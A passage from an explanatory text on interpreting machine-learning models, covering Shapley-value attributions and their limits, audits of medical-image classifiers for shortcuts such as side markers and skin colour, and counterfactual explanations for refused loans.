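Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients of this regression are the Shapley values if it includes every subset. They explain that a Shapley value is a difference between averages, and an average is the number that minimises squared error. If the regression uses only a sample of subsets, its coefficients are estimates of the Shapley values. Prescience also used sampling. It treated all the features derived from one monitor reading as a single group, and could explain a prediction in under five seconds.

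TreeSHAP, a later algorithm from the same research group, needs no sampling because it uses the structure of decision trees. An input follows one path of feature tests through a tree to a leaf, which holds the output. In Prescience's model for the next five minutes, no path has more than six tests, so whether an input reaches a particular leaf depends on at most six of the 3,905 features.

TreeSHAP works through each tree from the top. Where a split tests an absent feature, the original version follows both branches and weights each by the share of training examples that took it. On the way down, it keeps a running total for each size of subset, so it doesn't have to list every subset. The computation grows with the number of leaves and the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every feature. Because Shapley values are linear, TreeSHAP can add up the scores from all the trees.

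### What "absent" means

A trained model normally needs a value for every feature, so the phrase "the prediction when only A is present" has no meaning until someone decides what to put in place of the others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe three common choices:

- Marginal: draw the absent features from the data, regardless of the features that are present. To hide a tall patient's weight, use the weights of patients in general.
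- Conditional: draw them only from cases that match the features present. To hide a tall patient's weight, use the weights of tall patients.
- Single reference: take them from one fixed input, such as all zeros.

The first two give the same scores when the features are independent of each other, but correlated features can separate them sharply. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use the simplest possible case. The model's output is x₁, and it ignores x₂. In the data x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, and both are 0 half the time and 1 half the time. For an input where both are 1, the scores are:

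| Choice for absent features | Starting value | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Single reference (both 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

With conditional values, x₂ gets half the credit even though the model never uses it, because knowing x₂ reveals x₁. If x₂ is added first, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1. This is consistent with the null-effects rule, which applies to the value function v rather than to the model, because x₂ does affect v.

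Janzing and colleagues conclude that marginal values are the right choice. They treat the inputs as causes of the program's output and ask what would happen if someone set one input by hand. Setting x₂ by hand would not change the output. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP with conditional values and used marginal ones as an approximation, because conditional values are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues think SHAP should have been defined with marginal values.

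The main objection to marginal values is that they rely on inputs that never occur. In the example, they require the model's output for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, a combination absent from the data. For a hospital model, the equivalent might be a newborn's weight with an adult's height. As with film reviews cut down to fragments, the model's outputs for such inputs may mean little, yet they affect the scores. Janzing and colleagues respond that the question is about the program, which accepts any combination of inputs, even impossible ones. This is a good answer for someone debugging the program, but less so for a doctor who wants to know how the program behaves on real patients' data.

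Conditional values avoid most impossible inputs, but they require estimating how thousands of features depend on each other. They can also reveal that a model uses one feature as a stand-in for another. If a lender leaves gender out of its model but includes a close substitute, gender can still get a nonzero conditional score, while its marginal score is zero. An auditor who uses marginal values can still look for substitutes. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, trains a second classifier to guess a person's group from the Shapley values of the first model's decisions. If the second classifier does better than chance, the first model is treating the groups differently, even if both have the same approval rate.

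*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the choice depends on the question, with marginal values suited to questions about the model and conditional values to questions about relationships in the data. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) makes the choice depend on why features are correlated. If two features are correlated only because they share a cause, changing one doesn't change the other, and the causal scores equal the marginal ones. If the two features influence each other, the causal scores equal the conditional ones. Applying this method requires knowledge of the causal structure, which users often lack.

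All these options weaken the argument from uniqueness. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, point out that each value function has one Shapley value, but many value functions are possible and they give very different results. They prefer to use a single reference input and prove a separate uniqueness theorem for that approach, but the user must still choose the reference.

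They also object that averaging over data can give different scores to features that the model treats identically. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2, and both are 2 for the input being explained. If the first feature is 2 in 90% of cases and the second in only 10%, the first scores 0.1 and the second 0.9. Janzing and colleagues see no problem with this, because the scores explain why this output differs from the average, and the rarer value accounts for more of the difference. This reply is convincing as long as readers know that the scores are relative to an average.

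Whichever of these choices is made, a SHAP score doesn't show what would help a patient. *Null importance* (2026) defines a feature as causally irrelevant to an outcome if setting it to any value leaves the distribution of outcomes unchanged, which depends on the patients and not on the model. For example, Prescience's predicted risk rose at high levels of inspired oxygen. Lundberg and colleagues suggested that this might reflect differences between patients that the records didn't capture. Anaesthetists may give more oxygen to patients who are already at risk, in which case reducing the oxygen would be the wrong response.

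### What SHAP scores can't tell you about nearby changes

Early critics of Shapley explanations mostly relied on individual counterexamples. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result about the common practice of using the scores to predict what the model would do if a feature changed. For example, an applicant might want to know whether a higher income would improve their chances, or a developer whether a watermark affects a diagnosis.

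A case with one feature shows the problem. Suppose a loan model uses only income and gives an applicant a score of 0.5, while the average score is 0.3. Shapley values must add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the average, so income gets 0.2, whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's score or lower it. If the model gave other applicants higher scores, so that the average was 0.7, income would get −0.2, even though nothing had changed for this applicant or anyone with a similar income.

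The theorem extends this to many features under three conditions:

1. The attribution method is complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency property, with the average output over the baseline as the starting point. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients between a baseline and the input.
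2. The baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one such example is enough.
3. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with simple piecewise-linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "rising" and "falling". The theorem limits how well any decision rule can do in the worst case:

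specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the lowest probability of recognising the first behaviour across all models that have it, and sensitivity is the lowest probability of recognising the second. A coin flip gives 0.5 for both, and always answering "falling" gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. No rule based on the scores can make the two add up to more than 1. The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it further away until a rising model and a falling one have the same scores.

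So a positive score doesn't imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues found a published study of cancer trials that drew the second inference, taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

This is a worst-case result, and attributions might be more reliable for real models than for the ones in the proof. To address this, Bilodeau and colleagues proved that even for a very simple family of curves, f(x) = axⁿ − x with a chosen at random, the sign of the score is wrong at least a quarter of the time under mild conditions on the baseline. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and checked the attributions against the models' actual responses to changes in single features. In almost all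 the experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at finding which direction of change would raise the output and which features mattered locally. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was close to chance, although the researchers tested single pixels, which users rarely ask about.

Despite the theorem, a SHAP score is still a feature's correct share of the difference between a prediction and the average, if that is what the user wants to know. For a linear model, the scores also show how the output responds to each feature. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows how the output responds.

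Users can also change the feature and run the model again. Suppose the output never changes faster than L times the change in the feature, and the user wants to detect any effect of at least ε within a distance δ. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that n random queries can find such an effect with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ

and never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for about 92%. The cost rises steeply when features change together: ten pixels of a watermark need roughly 20,000 queries for a detection rate above 90%.

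The theorem limits what users can conclude from methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, but later papers sometimes misreport it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe it as a proof that the two properties can't coexist, but SHAP has both. Sarpong and Commey describe it as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

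### Correlated features and retrained models

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features can't represent some very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It shows that scores for groups of features can represent these functions, and proposes using them instead. Prescience had grouped its features because an anaesthetist has little use for separate scores for the six-second, one-minute and five-minute averages of the same reading.

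Caraker and colleagues proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rely on either one, and which one they rely on may depend on the random seed used in training. A ranking faithful to each model must then sometimes put the first feature on top and sometimes the second, so a ranking that stays the same for every model must either be wrong about some of them or leave the two features tied. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete (putting every pair of features in order) at once. The researchers checked the proof by computer.

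They also found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income are strongly correlated, and SHAP can rank each as the main factor in about half of 20 retrainings. Conditional values don't solve the problem when the two features have equal causal effects.

Their remedy, DASH, averages the SHAP scores of many separately trained models and reports a tie when two features can't be told apart. With at least 25 models, the order of a pair of features changed in fewer than 1% of repetitions. This suits a researcher who wants to know which features matter in a dataset, but it is less suitable for a lender explaining a refusal. The refusal came from one particular model, and the average may give a reason that model didn't use.

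## COVID-19 in chest X-rays: using heat maps and generated images to audit a classifier

In 2020 dozens of studies described neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee suspected that such networks had learned to recognise where an X-ray came from instead of the disease. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021), they trained classifiers in the same way, tested them on X-rays from other hospitals, and used heat maps and computer-generated images to find out what the classifiers relied on. They then edited individual X-rays to check some of the answers.

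### Positive and negative X-rays from different places

Few X-rays of COVID-19 patients were available early in the pandemic, so developers often took their positive images from one source and their negative images from another. DeGrave and colleagues copied this practice in their first dataset. It combined 408 images from GitHub-COVID, a public collection gathered from journal figures and websites, with 112,120 images from a single American hospital. Patients with COVID-19 appeared in 312 of the GitHub-COVID images and in none of the hospital's.

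Any consistent difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label almost perfectly. A model that identified only which collection an image came from would have an AUC of 0.9996 on this dataset.

For their second dataset, the researchers took both the 1,596 positive and the 96,270 negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. They expected fewer shortcuts here, but the negative images came from one hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

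They trained a standard image network five times on each dataset, with a different random split each time. The October 2020 preprint gives these average AUCs:

| Training data | New images from the same dataset | Images from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset (mixed sources) | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset (Valencia) | 0.995 | 0.70 |

An AUC of 0.5 is chance, so the first classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing, and the second lost about 60%. A news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) overstates the drop by reporting that accuracy fell by half.

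DeGrave and colleagues tested two other possible causes. Simpler models had the same problem, so the network's complexity wasn't the cause. The second possibility was that the journal figures showed unusually obvious cases of COVID-19, which would make the two datasets different tasks. When the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease, the AUC on the other dataset rose only from 0.70 to 0.74.

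The audit tested reconstructed classifiers. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers had published instructions for building their models instead of the trained models, and that the same instructions can produce many different networks because training is partly random. The audit is therefore strong evidence against the data and the instructions, but weaker evidence about any particular published network. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent. Several hospitals had installed one of them, COVID-Net, but possibly only for research.

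### How gradient heat maps work

The drop in AUC showed that something was wrong, but not what. To find the cause, the researchers made heat maps from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each pixel changes.

The simplest gradient map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ. These maps look speckled because the gradient can vary sharply between neighbouring pixels. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added.

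Averaging doesn't solve a second problem, called saturation. Suppose a classifier's output equals the brightness x of a text marker until x reaches 1, then stays flat, so that f(x) = min(x, 1). When x is 2, a slight change in brightness has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero and the map leaves the marker blank, even though erasing the marker would cut the output from 1 to 0. SmoothGrad gives the same result unless the noise is very large.

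**Grad-CAM** looks at a late layer of the network, where each channel is a coarse grid recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. It multiplies each activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation, adds up the results over all channels, and discards negative totals:

score at a location = max(0, Σₖ Aₖ × ∂f/∂Aₖ)

Here Aₖ is the activation of channel k at that location. (The original version first averages each channel's gradients over the whole grid.) Software then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so Grad-CAM highlights broad regions and can blur a small marker into its surroundings.

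**Integrated gradients** deals with saturation by comparing the image x with a baseline image x′, such as a completely black one. It moves from the baseline to the image in small steps, averages each pixel's gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

In the marker example with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so it averages 0.5. The marker's value changes by 2, so its score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the rise in the output. Like SHAP scores, the pixel scores always add up to the total change in the output.

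The result depends heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 2, the marker would score zero, as does any pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline. A black baseline therefore gives black pixels a score of zero, which is a serious drawback if the object of interest is a dark mole.

**Expected gradients**, the method used in the audit, averages over many baselines drawn from a set of images D:

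φᵢ = E [ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ], with x′ drawn from D and α drawn evenly between 0 and 1

If half the baseline images had a marker brightness of 0 and half had 2, the marker would score 0.5, the average of 1 and 0. Integrated gradients is the special case in which D contains a single image.

DeGrave and colleagues used the COVID-negative training images as D, so each map explained how the output for one X-ray differed from the average output for negative X-rays. For a few X-rays, they also tried baselines from the other dataset and got similar maps.

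They preferred this family of methods partly for its mathematical guarantee that important pixels get credit and unimportant ones don't, but that guarantee is limited. A pixel that the model always ignores scores zero, but a pixel that matters can also score zero, as the marker example shows. Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem also applies to expected gradients, so we can't infer from a region's high score what the classifier would do if that region changed.

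### What the heat maps highlighted

Some maps highlighted the lungs, where a radiologist would look. Many also highlighted the side markers, small letters that label the patient's left or right side and whose style differed between the positive and negative collections. Other maps highlighted arrows that authors had drawn on their journal figures, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart, or the shoulders. In one positive X-ray the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and in another the map highlighted only the diaphragm. Radiologists don't routinely use any of these areas outside the lungs to assess COVID-19.

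The researchers checked whether the highlighted pixels mattered by taking 100 X-rays that the classifier had labeled negative and replacing the top-scoring 10% of pixels with those of an average positive X-ray. This raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than replacing the same number of random pixels did. The test is weak because a map only has to do better than random selection to pass. Later experiments with planted shortcuts were a harder test.

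The maps also required a good deal of interpretation. A highlighted letter is easy to understand, but a highlighted shoulder could reflect the patient's position, the brightness of the bone or something nearby. Janizek warned in the Allen School's article that a classifier may appear to behave well if people look at only a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only when they look at many.

### Turning negative X-rays into positive ones

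DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained a CycleGAN, a system that learns to turn images of one kind into images of another, to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. People could then compare the two versions of an X-ray to see what had changed. The altered image is a visual counterfactual explanation.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. CycleGAN has two of these pairs. In one, generator G alters a negative X-ray x, and discriminator D compares the result with real positive X-rays y. They compete over this quantity:

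L_GAN = E[log D(y)] + E[log(1 − D(G(x)))]

D(y) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that y is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase L_GAN and the generator to decrease it. The generator can decrease it only by making images that the discriminator rates as likely to be real positives. The second pair, with generator F, converts images in the opposite direction.

Nothing in this contest keeps the patient the same. G could succeed by ignoring x and producing any convincing positive X-ray, and the researchers had no before-and-after pairs to train it on. CycleGAN solves this by penalising round trips that fail to restore the original image:

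L_cyc = E‖F(G(x)) − x‖₁ + E‖G(F(y)) − y‖₁

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between pixels. F can recover the original X-ray only if G has preserved most of it, so G learns to leave the patient's anatomy largely unchanged and alter the features that distinguish positive images from negative ones. Training one CycleGAN took about a week on a single graphics card.

When the CycleGAN turned a negative X-ray into a positive one, it made both lungs cloudier, which is a real sign of disease, and it made them clearer when going the other way. But it also frequently added or removed side markers and annotations, and it changed the brightness along the image borders.

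These images can reveal more than a heat map. They show the change itself as well as its location, including a faint change spread across both lungs. The generator also tends to pick up a wide range of differences between the groups, because it is trained to match the other group in every way the discriminator can detect.

The drawback is that the CycleGAN is trained without the classifier. It shows how two sets of images differ, but a classifier might use only a few of those differences. To check whether their classifiers used what the CycleGAN had changed, DeGrave and colleagues ran them on the altered X-rays. Measured against the original labels, the AUC fell from 0.991 to 0.14 on the first dataset and from 0.995 to 0.11 on the second. An AUC close to zero means that the ranking has almost completely reversed, so the CycleGAN must have changed most of what the classifiers used. But it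 changed the lungs, markers and borders together, so this result can't show how much each one mattered.

### Testing the explanations by editing X-rays

To test directly whether side markers affected the classifier, the researchers swapped only the markers between one positive and one negative X-ray. As a control, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, in case any cut-and-paste edit would affect its output.

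They tested the shoulders in a similar way. The shoulders tended to touch the top border in positive images and sit slightly lower in negative ones, and the heat maps highlighted them only in the positive images. This suggested that the classifier was using shoulders in the upper corners to identify positive images, so the researchers copied the shoulders of a negative X-ray into its top corners.

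| Edit | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | 4 of 1,000 |

A log odds of 0 means a probability of 50%. The new marker took the negative X-ray from −13.86 to −0.01, or from about one chance in a million to almost even odds. The positive X-ray went from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a probability of nearly 99%, so the classifier must have had other reasons for calling it positive. Moving the shoulders took the probability from about 0.001% to 0.8%. (The outputs printed beside that image differ by 6.47, slightly less than the reported 6.57.)

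In another pair of X-rays, the heat maps did not highlight the markers. Swapping those markers changed the log odds by less than 0.1, no more than swapping random patches did. In these examples, the maps correctly showed which markers mattered to the prediction.

The edits are the most convincing part of the audit. The heat maps suggested that the classifiers used markers and shoulders, and the edits confirmed it by changing those features and measuring the effect. But each number comes from a single image or pair, apart from one repetition of the shoulder test, which gave +5.42. The edits therefore show that these shortcuts could sway the classifier, but not how strongly they did so on average. Nauta and colleagues had better evidence of average effects because they pasted coloured patches into hundreds of images.

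### Shortcuts that a second hospital won't reveal

Developers usually look for shortcuts by testing a model on data from another hospital, but this reveals a shortcut only if it fails there. A COVID-19 classifier could use a patient's sex as a clue, or the projection, the direction in which the X-ray beam passed through the patient. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks could learn to recognise either from X-rays in one of their datasets and still do so in the other, with AUCs of about 0.95 or higher.

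The study's own data show how an external test can miss a shortcut. In both datasets, the proportion of women was 7.7 percentage points lower in the collection with COVID-19 cases than in the comparison collection. A model that used only the patient's sex would have an AUC of about 0.54 on either dataset, and an external test would not distinguish this small advantage from real skill. Front-to-back X-rays, however, were less common in the COVID-19 collection in the first dataset (26% against 40%) and much more common in the second (58% against 5%). A classifier that learned to use this difference in one dataset would do worse on the other, so an external test would expose the shortcut.

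The position of the shoulders differed in the same direction in both datasets, so it could have helped the classifiers even on images from elsewhere. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the classifiers' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. This is plausible, since about half of the performance disappeared on outside data and shared shortcuts probably explain some of the rest, though the researchers didn't measure how much.

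Other shortcuts are hard to see in a heat map because they affect the whole image. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which vary with a hospital's equipment and software. They randomly split 46,894 normal X-rays into two groups and altered the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only sharpness. They trained another network for contrast in the same way.

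They then applied these "detectives" to collections of COVID-19 X-rays. If a network can separate positive from negative cases using only sharpness, sharpness is a potential shortcut in that collection. On COVIDx, a public dataset released by the developers of COVID-Net, the AUC was 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three collections assembled by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56.

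Zhang and colleagues also compared a classifier trained on COVIDx with one trained on X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group. The positive and negative cases in the Henry Ford data came from the same hospitals over the same months.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same source | AUC on three outside collections |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

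The classifier with less impressive results was much better. Its stable AUC suggests that a network can learn something real about COVID-19 from chest X-rays, but far less than the near-perfect scores of 2020 implied. Each shortcut test finds only the shortcut its designers thought of. It checks whether that shortcut is available in the data, which doesn't prove that a particular classifier uses it.

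### Five skin-cancer classifiers and two dermatologists

The Washington group next applied generated images to skin cancer, working with dermatologists at Stanford. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. They released the study in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

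Two of the five classifiers, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were smartphone apps that anyone could download. The researchers extracted the apps' networks from the installation files, so this audit examined products in actual use. ModelDerm was an early version of a product later approved in Europe, and DeepDerm was an existing copy of a famous academic model. For the fifth, SIIM-ISIC, the researchers retrained a smaller version of a competition winner.

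They began with heat maps from expected gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM, but learned little from them. The maps indicated at most that the classifier was relying on the mole, and weren't always consistent even on that. Lee explained in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* that the relevant attributes in dermatology overlap and appear as differences in texture and tone. A map that highlights a mole can't show whether the classifier is responding to its colour, its pattern or its redness.

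For the generated images, the researchers adapted a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration. Unlike CycleGAN, it trains the generator together with the classifier under audit. The generator receives a photograph and a target output, such as a 5% or 95% chance of melanoma, and training minimises a sum of three penalties:

L_G = L_GAN + 3 L_rec + L_f

L_GAN is high when the new image looks unrealistic, L_rec is high when the generator can't reconstruct the original from it, and L_f is high when the classifier's output is far from the target. The generator makes two versions of each photograph, one that the classifier labels benign and one that it labels malignant.

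Including the classifier doesn't guarantee that every change affects its prediction. In the original method, the discriminator compared generated images only with real images that had received a similar prediction. To show the problem, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on images without dots, then added a red dot to every melanoma in the generator's training data. The original method changed the dot along with the mole, which would have led an auditor to believe that the classifier used the dot. When the researchers let the discriminator compare generated images with real images of every kind, the generator stopped changing the dot. CycleGAN has the same weakness, since each of its discriminators receives real images from only one group. This is another reason the COVID-19 audit needed its direct edits.

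Two dermatologists then examined pairs of images without knowing which classifier each pair was made for or which version that classifier considered malignant. For each classifier, the researchers made new pairs from 100 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument, and 92 ordinary clinical photographs. The dermatologists first described the differences in their own words, and the researchers turned those descriptions into a standard list for the remaining pairs.

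| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers |
|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant for all five, except ModelDerm on dermoscopic images |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant |
| Pinker surrounding skin | More benign for DeepDerm, more malignant for Scanoma |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes more malignant in clinical photographs |
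| Prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm |

Dermatologists also use the first two attributes, and a darker mole was the most common difference for every classifier. The researchers found no medical literature that treats the other three as standard signs of melanoma. Roxana Daneshjou, one of the senior authors, suggested in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier might link hair with cancer because many of the melanomas in its training data happened to be on hairy skin.

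Darker surrounding skin also pushed predictions towards "malignant" in clinical photographs, most noticeably for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The generated images couldn't show whether the cause was skin tone or dim lighting, because the generator may change both together. Either would be a problem, since many cameras reproduce dark skin less accurately.

As in the COVID-19 audit, the researchers tested an explanation by altering the images. Colour was the only attribute they could reliably change by itself, so they shifted it in all 20,260 of their dermoscopic images. Making the images pinker moved DeepDerm's predictions towards benign, by as much as 0.17 on average on a 0-to-1 scale, and Scanoma's towards malignant. Both effects matched what the dermatologists had found. An app's prediction for a mole could therefore depend on the lighting or the phone's camera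 settings.

This test used far more images than the marker swaps, but it directly confirms only the finding about colour. The evidence for hair and skin grooves still comes from the generated images. How often an attribute appeared in the pairs is a rough guide to how strongly it affects a classifier, because dermatologists may overlook a subtle change with a large effect. The audit could also easily miss a feature that is rare in the images examined, such as coloured patches.

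### Shortcut audits since 2024

*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang and Cole-Lewis, 2024) describes a similar framework at Google, which combines generated images with review by experts from several disciplines, who interpret the visual cues associated with a model's predictions. In 2025, the SemanticLens researchers searched a network's internal units for concepts. This method can reveal a suspicious unit without generating any images, but an auditor still has to find out how much that unit affects predictions.

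Much of the work on chest X-rays has shifted to removing shortcuts before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoQC, a free tool that standardises X-rays, erases text and flags doubtful images for a radiologist. The researchers built and tested it with data from 39 centres in seven countries. AutoQC removed all the annotations from 88.5% of test images, and a further 8.9% had none to remove. In about 0.5% of images, it misclassified jewellery or metal on clothing as text and painted over part of the lungs.

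Selby and colleagues also tested whether text in the images affected networks trained to classify an X-ray's projection. Erasing the text from the test images made a network trained on the original images significantly less accurate, so it had been relying on the text. Networks trained on images without text did well on test images with or without it. This repeats the marker experiment on a larger scale and adds retraining, which shows that a network can classify projections without using the text.

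Erasing text leaves other shortcuts in place. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which developers removed everything outside the lungs, including markers, and the remaining images still contained shortcuts. AutoQC is also designed to even out differences in brightness and contrast between manufacturers, but it addresses only the shortcuts its developers anticipated.

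## A refused loan: telling an applicant what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation tells a rejected applicant what change to the application would have led the model to approve it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave the example of someone with an income of £30,000 who learns that £45,000 would have been enough. They argued that explanations should help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time. In their view, none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic, so a lender can offer counterfactuals without publishing its algorithm.

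A counterfactual describes the model, so it can be correct even if the model relies on irrelevant factors. A lender could correctly tell an applicant "you would have been approved if you had been born in early January" if its model favored that birth date enough to change the decision, even though birthdays have nothing to do with repaying debts.

### Searching for the nearest approval

Training adjusts a model's weights to fit a fixed set of examples. The search for a counterfactual keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the applicant's data. Wachter and colleagues look for the changed input x′ that solves

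min over x′, max over λ: λ [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the original application, f is the model's score, y′ is the score the applicant needs, and d is the distance between the two applications. The first term penalises missing the target score, and the second penalises large changes. If λ is small, the search returns an application close to the original that would still fail. The procedure therefore solves for x′, increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to the target.

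Suppose a lender approves an application when

0.04 × income (in thousands of dollars) + 0.01 × credit score − 9 ≥ 0

An applicant with an income of $40,000 and a credit score of 640 gets a total of 1.6 + 6.4 − 9 = −1, and the lender refuses the loan. Suppose that only income can change, and that the distance is the change in income, in thousands of dollars, divided by 15. With λ = 10, the search stops at an extra $22,900, which isn't quite enough. With λ = 100, it reaches $24,800, and it approaches the correct answer of $25,000 as λ grows.

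In a complicated model, the search can give different results depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result. The others can serve as alternative suggestions.

### How the choice of distance changes the advice

The applicant could also succeed with 100 more credit points, or with $10,000 more income and 60 more points. Any combination works if four times the extra income (in thousands of dollars) plus the extra points is at least 100. Someone must decide how many dollars are equivalent to one credit point before calling any of these changes the nearest.

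Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance between people's values and the median value:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

A feature that varies widely among applicants can then change more for the same distance, and a few extremely high incomes have little effect on the scale. Adding up absolute changes also tends to produce advice that alters only a few features, while adding up squared changes spreads the alteration over many. Here is what several measures recommend to the same applicant:

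| Measure of distance | Nearest approval |
|---|---|
| Absolute changes, with income in thousands of dollars | $25,000 more income |
| Absolute changes, with income in single dollars | 100 more credit points |
| Absolute changes divided by MADs of $15,000 and 50 points | $25,000 more income |
| Absolute changes divided by MADs of $15,000 and 80 points | 100 more credit points |
| Squared changes, after dividing by $15,000 and 50 points | $14,750 more income and 41 more points |

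Every row uses the same applicant and model. The third and fourth rows differ only in how much credit scores vary in the reference group, so a lender could change its advice by calculating the MAD from a different set of people.

Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their entrance exam score and their race. They then asked what would have given each student an average predicted grade, which the dataset codes as zero. They used squared distance, first on the raw numbers and then with each feature scaled by its standard deviation. These are the results for two students with below-average predictions:

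| Student | Actual grade average and exam score | Counterfactual, raw distance | Counterfactual, scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black student, predicted −0.77 | 3.3 and 28.0 | 5.3 and 28.9, and white | 3.4 and 33.4, and white |
| White student, predicted −0.57 | 2.7 and 18.3 | 8.4 and 20.6 | 2.9 and 34.1 |

Grade averages have a much smaller range than exam scores, so an impossible grade average of 8.4 counted as a modest change under the raw distance. Scaling fixed this. The researchers also had to restrict race to 0 or 1, because the unrestricted search had proposed values such as −0.3.

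In Wachter and colleagues' examples, the counterfactual for both Black students changed the student's race to white. The students can't act on this, but it shows that the model's treatment of them depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race was irrelevant, because it reveals only some of the facts on which the decision depended.

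### Advice that an applicant can follow

A counterfactual meant as advice, which researchers call recourse, has to satisfy more conditions than one meant as evidence. It should change only things the applicant can change. A search for counterfactuals can hold race and place of birth fixed and let age or education only increase, but it can't easily determine whether a particular person could earn another $25,000.

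The altered application must also be realistic. The search might otherwise produce a 21-year-old with 15 years in the same job. Applied to images, the same kind of search produces adversarial examples, in which a barely visible change makes a classifier give a completely different answer. Wachter and colleagues note that such images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. The audits of X-ray and skin-cancer classifiers used trained image generators partly to avoid this problem.

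One suggestion may be of no use to a particular applicant, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different ones. DiCE, short for "diverse counterfactual explanations", a method that Mothilal, Sharma and Tan published in 2020, searches for a whole set at once. It rewards sets whose members reach the desired result, stay close to the original and differ from each other. To measure the differences, it builds a grid K from the distances between each pair of counterfactuals cᵢ and cⱼ, and calculates the grid's determinant:

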